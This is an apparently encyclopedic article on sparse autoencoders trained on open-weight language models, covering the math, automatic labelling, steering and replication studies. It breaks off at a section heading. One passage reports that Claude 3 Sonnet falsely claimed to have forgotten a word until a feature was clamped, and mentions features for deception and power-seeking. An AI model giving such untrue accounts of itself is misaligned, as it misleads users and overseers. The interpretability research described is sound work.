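# Sparse autoencoders trained by independent groups on large open-weight language models

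## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what was reported on closed models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a short list of active features. Many features match something a person can name, such as a landmark, a bug in a program or a piece of flattery. In 2024 Anthropic trained very large sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI did the same on GPT-4. Both models are closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the replies but cannot download the parameters or record the activity inside. Several other groups, including the company Goodfire, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, have since trained and released sparse autoencoders for open-weight models, whose parameters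 anyone can download. Outsiders can use these to check which of the closed-model findings hold in other models.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, typically a list of several thousand numbers, and every layer of the model reads that vector and adds something to it. This vector is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are the activations there. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced features that earlier layers write into the stream and later layers read out. The residual stream is therefore a natural place to look for the information a model has available partway through its computation.

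A single number in a large language model's activations rarely seems to stand for one concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave an explanation that Anthropic's later work builds on, in which a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. A space of 4,000 dimensions has only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. A model can therefore store more concepts than the space has dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, concepts interfere, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference is low as long as few concepts are active at once, and most concepts are absent from most text.

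Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far this carries over to real language models. Two years later, Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) still described the idea as largely an intuition, with some support from the success of sparse autoencoders.

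### Encoder, decoder and loss

If superposition is roughly right, the task is to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder learns them from examples, in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a strength for each of $F$ features:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers, and ReLU turns every negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the features' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

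$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. This one does the opposite, with $F$ much larger than the number of dimensions, and a penalty keeps most features at zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, used this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

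The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, an L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the error. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, training could avoid the penalty by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. The loss does not measure what the features mean, and Templeton and colleagues say it is only a proxy for the interpretable features they want.

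A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose activations have just two numbers, and the dictionary (the full set of learned features) has three features, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$, each of length 1. Let the encoder use the same directions with a bias of $-0.5$ for every feature, let the decoder's bias be zero, and let $\lambda = 1$. For a token with activation $x = (2.0, 0.3)$, the encoder computes

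- $2.0 - 0.5 = 1.5$ for feature 1,
- $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$ for feature 2, which ReLU sets to zero,
- $-1.44 - 0.5 = -1.94$ for feature 3, which ReLU also sets to zero.

The reconstruction is $1.5 \times (1, 0) = (1.5, 0)$. Its squared error is $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.34$, the penalty is 1.5, and the loss is 1.84. The reconstruction now uses only one feature and omits the activation's small second component.

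The example also shows a known defect. If feature 1 had strength 2.0, the squared error would fall to 0.09, but the penalty would rise to 2.0 and the loss to 2.09. Training therefore prefers the worse reconstruction. This is shrinkage: an L1 penalty systematically pulls active features below their proper strength. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the GPT-4 paper, got rid of it by dropping the penalty and fixing the number of active features directly:

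$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. With $k = 1$ and no biases, the toy dictionary gives feature 1 its full strength of 2.0, and only the 0.09 of error remains. Every token gets exactly $k$ features regardless of its complexity, which Gao and colleagues concede is probably not optimal. Goodfire kept the older ReLU design for its first Llama dictionary, partly because it worried that TopK dictionaries contain some features that are active very often. *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, an August 2026 study of reasoning in language models, still uses TopK to avoid shrinkage.

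Two statistics describe almost every dictionary. L0 is the average number of active features per token. Over $N$ tokens,

$$L_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \|f(x_n)\|_0$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. In the toy example the token has one active feature. A TopK dictionary has an L0 of $k$ by design, while with an L1 penalty researchers have to tune $\lambda$ and see what L0 comes out. A low L0 makes for shorter explanations of each token, but it does not by itself make the features meaningful.

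The other statistic is the share of dead features, which never activate. Both companies counted a feature as dead if it stayed at zero over 10 million tokens. Dead features waste computation and make an autoencoder's reported size misleading.

### Automatic labels

The features in a newly trained dictionary are unlabeled directions. Nobody can work out by hand what activates each of millions of features, so researchers use another language model to label them. For its Llama-3-8B dictionary, Goodfire collected passages that activated a feature, from weakly to strongly, and asked Claude what they had in common. Claude's answer is the feature's automatic label.

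There are several ways to score a label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a procedure in which a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Goodfire asked a model to use the label to distinguish a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. In a harder version, the wrong answers came from features with similar labels. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus grade activating passages from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match).

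An inaccurate label can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores well, although the feature does not activate on most uses of the word. Anthropic's 0-to-3 grading would presumably not detect the mistake either, because it covers only passages where the feature is active, and all of those contain "stop". Detecting it requires testing whether the feature activates whenever the labelled concept appears, which Templeton and colleagues report having trouble measuring at scale. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

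Labels also come entirely from the input text, so they do not describe how a feature affects the output. Goodfire noticed that many of the most influential features activate on punctuation or special formatting tokens, and that Claude tended to label these features after the token rather than the information stored there. Anthropic measured a similar gap on two example prompts, where the strength of a feature's activation had a correlation of only 0.12 with the effect of switching that feature off.

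### Steering

To find out what a feature does, researchers change it while the model runs. The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Anthropic and Goodfire both used a version called clamping, which sets the feature to a chosen value $c$. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, they first write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, and change only the reconstruction. The result is

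$$x' = \hat{x} + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i + \varepsilon = x + \big(c - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i$$

so whatever the dictionary failed to capture passes through untouched. In the toy example, clamping feature 3 from 0 to 2 moves the activation from $(2.0, 0.3)$ to $(0.8, -1.3)$. The model's remaining layers then carry on from the altered vector.

Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers because the units differ. Templeton and colleagues express the strength, $c$, as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the training data, and typically tried values between −10 and 10. Goodfire used values between −1 and 1 times the maximum activation it had observed. Ronge and colleagues describe their coefficient as a multiple of the feature's current output, which is added to that output. Anthropic found that interesting effects usually required values beyond those the feature reaches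 in normal text, and that extreme values, such as 100 times the maximum, produced nonsense like one endlessly repeated token.

### What Anthropic reported on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In each, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The table compares them with OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4. Its live-feature counts are the total number of features minus the dead share.

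| Model | Features | Dead | Live (approx.) | Position in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | halfway |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | halfway |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | halfway |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million | five-sixths |

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones also occur on similar bridges and other landmarks. It also activates on descriptions of the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages, and on photographs, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers clamped the feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

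A feature for errors in code is perhaps better evidence, because the researchers tried to disprove their own interpretation of it. It activated on a misspelled variable in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it is not a typo detector. It also activated on division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. Clamping it to −5 times the maximum on faulty code made the model output the result the code would have given without the bug.

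The paper acknowledges that these examples are hand-picked. For a fairer sample, the team had Claude 3 Opus write and score explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features were significantly easier to explain on average. This supports the view that features are a better unit than neurons, but it does not establish that most labels are right. The largest dictionary was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries, and the team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with around a billion live features.

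Anthropic also found features for deception, secrecy, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. In one case study, the researchers asked the model to forget a word. By default it replied that it had, which is untrue because a model of this kind cannot delete part of its own input. Clamping a feature for inner conflict to twice its maximum led the model to reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The case study used a single prompt. From this and the other safety examples, the researchers concluded that the features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that the work does not show that any of them is.

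In one appendix, the researchers test whether a dictionary is necessary by comparing feature steering with a simpler method. The simpler method takes a few texts that contain a concept and a few that do not, and steers with the difference between their average activations. Feature steering worked for all seven concepts tested, and the simpler method worked for two. But the researchers had chosen the seven because feature steering already worked on them, and they gave the simpler method only a handful of examples. They note that it may do as well or better with more data.

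### What OpenAI reported on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues focused more on training method than on individual features. They trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, and only 7% of the features died. Without countermeasures, they had seen up to 90% die. Most of the improvement came from initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. As a result, OpenAI's dictionary had more live features than Anthropic's largest, which was nominally twice the size.

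To measure what the reconstruction leaves out, they ran GPT-4 with its residual stream at that one layer replaced by the dictionary's version. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. A more common measure compares the drop in performance with the drop caused by setting the layer's activations to zero, and the same dictionary scores 98.2% on it. Zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any dictionary scores well by comparison, so the same caution applies to high scores of this sort on open models.

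Gao and colleagues found many features with recognisable patterns, but wrote that a large fraction of the random activations they looked at, especially in GPT-4, did not yet correspond cleanly to one concept. Their paper lists steering as a possible future application and reports no steering of GPT-4, though OpenAI later steered GPT-4o with what it called persona features. OpenAI published a viewer that let outsiders see examples of what activates a GPT-4 feature. But OpenAI released working dictionaries only for GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model, so outsiders could not run experiments on GPT-4's features.

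### Three claims to test on open models

Ronge and colleagues take two claims from Anthropic's papers as the ones that matter, that sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features and that these features can steer a model. Stated so that an experiment could count against them, and with the hope about safety added, the claims are:

1. **Features match their labels.** A feature activates when the concept in its label is present, and stays inactive when it is absent.
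2. **Steering changes the output as the label predicts.** Strengthening a feature brings the labelled concept into the output and suppressing it takes the concept out, without wrecking the rest of the text.
3. **Features help with a safety task.** Someone with access to the dictionary detects or prevents a harmful behaviour better than someone using simpler tools.

The claim about labels can hold for a feature even when the claim about steering does not. Goodfire reported in 2024 that some features of Llama-3-8B were easy to steer with, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. It guessed that some features are spread over several layers, so a dictionary for one layer captures only part of them. Anthropic expressly did not make the safety claim, so there is no closed-model result to repeat. The comparison with simpler tools is a demanding test, because a feature labelled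 "deception" is of little practical use if a few well-chosen questions to the model reveal as much.

A group counts as independent here if it is neither Anthropic nor OpenAI and did not develop the model it studies. Researchers who use someone else's released dictionary, such as Ronge and colleagues, also count. Independent groups may still have a commercial interest in their work. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, offered its Llama features through a demo and an API, both of which it had deprecated by February 2026. Independent groups may also use closed models, as Goodfire did when it used Claude to label the features in its first dictionary.

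Results from an open model are relevant to Claude or GPT-4 only if different models learn similar features, an assumption known as universality. Ronge and colleagues adopt a weak form of it, that similar tasks, data and designs lead to similar features. Under this assumption, a success on Llama is decent evidence that the method works in general, but a failure is harder to interpret because the cause could be the method, a smaller dictionary or a less capable model.

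Knowing the sizes of the closed models would help to separate these explanations, but they are not public. Anthropic calls Claude 3 Sonnet its medium-sized model and withheld the parameter count for safety and competitive reasons. OpenAI reports compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. The expansion factor (Goodfire's term for the ratio of features to dimensions) can be calculated for any open model but is unknown for Claude 3 Sonnet. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held fixed, larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Any claim that Claude 3 Sonnet is similar in size to Llama 3.3 70B, for which Goodfire later released a dictionary, is a guess.

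## EleutherAI and Fudan: dictionaries for Llama 8B models and distilled R1

EleutherAI and OpenMOSS published their dictionaries and the code that trained them. Most of this work is on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small enough for a university group to study on one or a few GPUs. Both groups also covered distilled versions of DeepSeek R1, which are smaller models trained on R1's outputs. R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

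EleutherAI's "R1" dictionary is for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, according to its model card, *sae-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k*. The original R1 has 671 billion parameters, and only Goodfire's later dictionaries cover it. The table lists the main releases and a dictionary from the Moscow institute AIRI.

| Trained by | Model | Position in the model | Features |
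|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B | residual stream, every layer | 131,072 |
| EleutherAI | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | feedforward blocks | about 65,000 |
| OpenMOSS | Llama 3.1 8B | four positions in each of 32 layers | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
| OpenMOSS | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | residual stream, layer 15 | about 32,000 |
| AIRI | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | layer 19 | 65,536 |

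EleutherAI also trained dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and used them to test its labelling method. Its *Sparse Autoencoders* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes dictionaries for smaller models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and three sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's own family of research models.

### Training without stored activations

Activations take up far more space than text. According to *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), the paper on OpenMOSS's Llama 3.1 dictionaries, a token of text takes 2 bytes and its activation vector about 8,000. Anthropic saved activations to disk before training its sparse autoencoders. *Llama Scope* estimates that doing this for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second.

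EleutherAI's *sparsify* (2024), an open-source training library, avoids this by training the dictionary on each batch of activations as the language model produces it, then discarding the batch. But every new choice of settings requires running the language model over the text again. One of the library's example commands trains TopK dictionaries for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on eight GPUs, with at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each.

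OpenMOSS's code works in a similar way but keeps a buffer of activations in memory. The dictionary trains on random samples from this buffer. Once half the activations have been used, the language model generates new ones to replace them and the program shuffles the buffer. Shuffling helps because activations from the same document resemble one another. This setup allowed He and colleagues to train a dictionary for an 8-billion-parameter model on a single Nvidia A100.

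### How EleutherAI writes and scores labels

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes EleutherAI's labelling pipeline. The pipeline records where each feature activates in 10 million tokens of web text. It then shows 40 short passages that activate the feature, with the activating tokens highlighted, to Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, an open-weight model, and asks it to describe the feature. A language model then scores the description.

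Instead of having the model predict activation strengths, as in the older method, Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no test. Their two main scores are:

- **Detection.** The scoring model sees the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out those that activate the feature.
- **Fuzzing.** The scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

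A label that names the right word but omits the context the feature needs to activate can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection includes passages where the feature does not activate, so it could reveal that the "stop" feature described earlier is mislabelled, but only if some of those passages contain the word "stop", and few randomly chosen passages will.

Another score, intervention scoring, is based on a feature's effect on the output. The pipeline steers the model with the feature and measures how much easier the label becomes to guess from the generated text. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description of the input text explains when the feature activates.

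In a blog post, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods. The paper reports a cost of $200 per million features for its own set-up. Llama's labels were somewhat worse than Claude's but usable.

The labels vary in quality. Paulo and Belrose (2025) labelled every feature of a dictionary for Pythia 160M in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. The average detection score was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Half of the test passages activated the feature, so guessing would score about 0.5.

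Scores also depend on the details of the procedure. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest activations described those passages precisely but often missed the weaker ones, while labels written from passages sampled evenly across all strengths were sometimes too vague to be useful. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), such choices account for most of the variation in label scores. Scores from different groups' pipelines are therefore not comparable.

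### Llama Scope

Llama Scope consists of 256 dictionaries, with two widths at each of four positions in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One position is the residual stream after the layer. Two others are the outputs of the layer's attention block, which moves information between tokens, and its feedforward block, which processes each token separately. The remaining 64 dictionaries are transcoders, a variant that predicts the feedforward block's output from its input. Covering every layer lets researchers follow a computation through the model, which they cannot do with a dictionary at one layer, like Anthropic's for Claude 3 Sonnet. However, even the wider Llama Scope dictionaries are much narrower than Anthropic's largest, which had 256 times as many features.

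He et al. used TopK with 50 active features per token, but started training with 4,096 and reduced the number to 50 over the first tenth of the run. Without this gradual reduction, some features did not activate until about a third of the way through. After training, they replaced the rule of exactly 50 features per token with a fixed threshold that lets through 50 on average, so a complicated token can have more. This barely changed reconstruction quality.

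The team sampled 768 features from three layers to check whether they made sense. GPT-4o described each feature from its 20 strongest activations and graded how consistent the pattern was. In a manual check of a subset, about 10% had no recognisable pattern. Because the evaluation covered only the strongest activations, it gives little evidence about whether the other 90% match their labels on weaker ones.

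The wider dictionaries also contained more specific features, as wider dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet did. One of them had a feature for Brexit, while the most similar feature in a narrower dictionary responded to historical movements in general.

OpenMOSS trained all its dictionaries on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which only continues text, but most people use the instruction-tuned version. The dictionaries transferred to that version without much loss, except at the last layer. Replacing layer 15's activations with their reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.162 on the base model and by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model with chat data. He et al. caution that the smaller increase may only reflect that chat text is easier to predict from imperfectly reconstructed activations. Ronge et al. later used Llama Scope to study a coffee feature.

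*Llama Scope R1* (2025), a page on the feature-browsing site Neuronpedia, offers OpenMOSS's dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model distilled from R1.

### "Reasoning features" in a distilled R1

The AIRI dictionary is for the same distilled Llama. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chats and half from R1's reasoning, and then looked for features involved in reasoning. They first compared R1's reasoning on a set of problems with the reference solutions to find words that R1 used much more often. After removing words common in ordinary books, they selected ten, such as "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively".

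They then gave every feature a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = a_i\, H_i^{0.7} - b_i$$

Here $a_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all feature activation close to the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and $b_i$ is its share everywhere else. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds across the ten words. A feature that activates around only one of them has $H_i = 0$ and cannot score above zero. One that responds equally to two of them and to none of the others has $H_i = \log 2 / \log 10 \approx 0.30$, which multiplies $a_i$ by 0.43. The researchers inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

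The team then steered the model by adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 9 of the 46 features improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point, 29 made little difference and 8 reduced it by up to 4 points. The team also tested those nine features, plus feature 3942, which shortened the reasoning, on AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition) and GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions). The table gives accuracy by majority vote over four answers and the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens.

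| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six features improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, which is some evidence that they affect reasoning, but the gains are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% means four more correct answers, and it is the best result out of ten features. The MATH-500 gains are partly due to selection, since the team had chosen nine of the features because they did well on that benchmark. Galichin and colleagues suggest that the features prolong the model's thinking, but feature 61104, which had the largest gain, made the reasoning slightly shorter.

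They also checked whether the 46 features exist in the original Llama 3.1 8B, before distillation. None had a close match in a dictionary trained on that model with ordinary text, and 4% had one after further training on reasoning text. After further training on both the distilled model and reasoning text, 51% or 60% had a match, depending on which came first. This fits the idea that distillation created the features. But the method missed at least 40% of them even in the distilled model, where all of them exist, so finding no match is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

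### Reasoning or only certain words?

A search that starts from ten words may find only features that activate on those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* on several open-weight models, including the distilled Llama, for which they used AIRI's dictionary.

Ma and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the problem. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", stored along one direction with strength 1. Suppose the rest of what makes it reasoning varies from text to text and has the same total strength, but spread over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. An L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ causes the shrinkage described earlier, subtracting 0.25 from every strength and setting any strength below 0.25 to zero. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, but by their bound, less than 1.5%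 of the squared strength of the rest survives. They prove a similar result for TopK.

They picked the 100 features in each dictionary whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into ordinary text. This noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on which of the 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset they tested. In AIRI's dictionary, the figure was 77% with one set of reasoning texts and 59% with another.

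Google's Gemini 3 Pro then tried to produce counterexamples for the features that had passed. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated a feature to at least half of its maximum, and it paraphrased reasoning texts until the activation fell below 5%. It classified none of the 248 features tested, including 40 from AIRI's dictionary, as genuine reasoning features.

This is a strong warning about labels, but it does not directly refute Galichin and colleagues. Ma and colleagues chose their features by a different criterion from ReasonScore, so the 46 may not be among them. The test is also very strict, since a capable model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions to each feature. Probably few features of any kind would pass. Ma and colleagues note that reasoning could still be spread across many features, or mixed with cue words in a single feature. Their steering experiment covered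 only three features, in a different model, Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA Diamond.

### Different random seeds, different features

Anyone who describes "the features of Llama 3 8B" assumes that the features belong to the model and are not an accident of training the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle).

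Dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, while dictionaries of 131,000 features for a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label had a detection score of 0.87, but its counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Any single dictionary therefore probably lacks many features that another run would find. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger and more when they were trained longer. TopK dictionaries, the kind that both EleutherAI and OpenMOSS released, overlapped less than those with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather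 than a list of the model's true features.

A follow-up by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), softens this conclusion. They estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in another run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they still reflected reproducible structure. For example, two runs may find the same plane in the activations but describe it with different pairs of axes. If so, the seed problem is less serious for common, influential features and worse for anyone looking for a single rare one.

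### Comparison with partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked whether the usual quality measures distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. All six researchers except Korznikov had also worked on the reasoning features.

They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time and some far more common than others. All four dictionary designs explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, largely the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

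Real models come with no list of true features, so there the researchers compared normal dictionaries with deliberately handicapped ones:

- **Frozen decoder.** The features' directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, which largely fixes what activates each feature, and the decoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start.

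The table shows results for one design at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as a person's profession; random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether swapping feature values changes one fact, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about that city.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
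|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

The team measured label scores on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, where the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on these measures do not show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

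That conclusion seems right, but the comparison is weaker evidence against sparse autoencoders than it appears. The close matches come mainly from the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Labels describe what activates a feature, so the frozen encoder is a fairer control for them, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

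The causal editing scores on Llama 3 8B mostly show that the test is weak. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5. One frozen-decoder dictionary had an explained variance of zero and probing results at chance, yet it scored 0.485. The fully trained dictionary scored only slightly higher, at 0.533.

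Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training the three handicapped versions alongside any new dictionary and reporting the gap on each measure. This takes little compute for the 8-billion-parameter models here, since each dictionary in their experiments took about 12 hours on one A100.

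## Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B

EleutherAI and OpenMOSS worked on models with at most 8 billion parameters. In December 2024 Goodfire announced a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Goodfire wrote in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that, to its knowledge, this was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. At first, outsiders could use the dictionary only through Goodfire's API. On 10 January 2025 the company released it for download, along with a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes (70 billion at 2 bytes each), so anyone without several large GPUs still needed a hosted service to run experiments.

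### Size and training data

The dictionary covers only the residual stream after layer 50 of the model's 80 layers. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, an average token activates 121 features, compared with 91 in the dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which used the dictionary to analyse text, gives its size as 65,536 features. The residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, so the expansion factor is 8, the same as for the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) used smaller dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B, with 8,192 features, one per dimension.

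The size of the file is a useful check on these numbers. The encoder and the decoder each have 65,536 × 8,192 weights. At 4 bytes per weight, the two together take

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 4 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion bytes},$$

which matches the 4.3 GB file in Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, the dictionary's page on Hugging Face.

This dictionary is small compared with those trained on closed models. Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet had 512 times as many features, or roughly 190 times as many counting only live features, and Anthropic's smallest had 16 times as many. Rare concepts needed larger dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, so many specific concepts that Llama 3.3 70B represents probably have no feature of their own in this dictionary.

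Goodfire trained the dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million real conversations with chatbots that it had settled on in its earlier work on Llama-3-8B. Dictionaries trained on web text had interesting features but did not transfer well to chat. Goodfire suspected this was because web text lacks a chat model's special formatting tokens, where many influential features activate. Mixing chat with web text gave more varied features, but more of them were dead or very rare, and they seemed less suitable for steering. Goodfire guessed that features become interpretable before they become good for steering, so spreading the same amount of training over more concepts leaves many features not fully developed.

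Despite the narrow training data, Goodfire found groups of features for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, the sounds and letters of words, and several uses of names. It also found features for fine distinctions between types of behaviour, but had not verified that these features affected the output differently.

The January announcement includes no figure for how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, so we can't compare it with the 65% of variance explained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Goodfire acknowledges that the dictionary captures only a fraction of the model's computation, partly because the training data was limited.

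### Talking like a pirate

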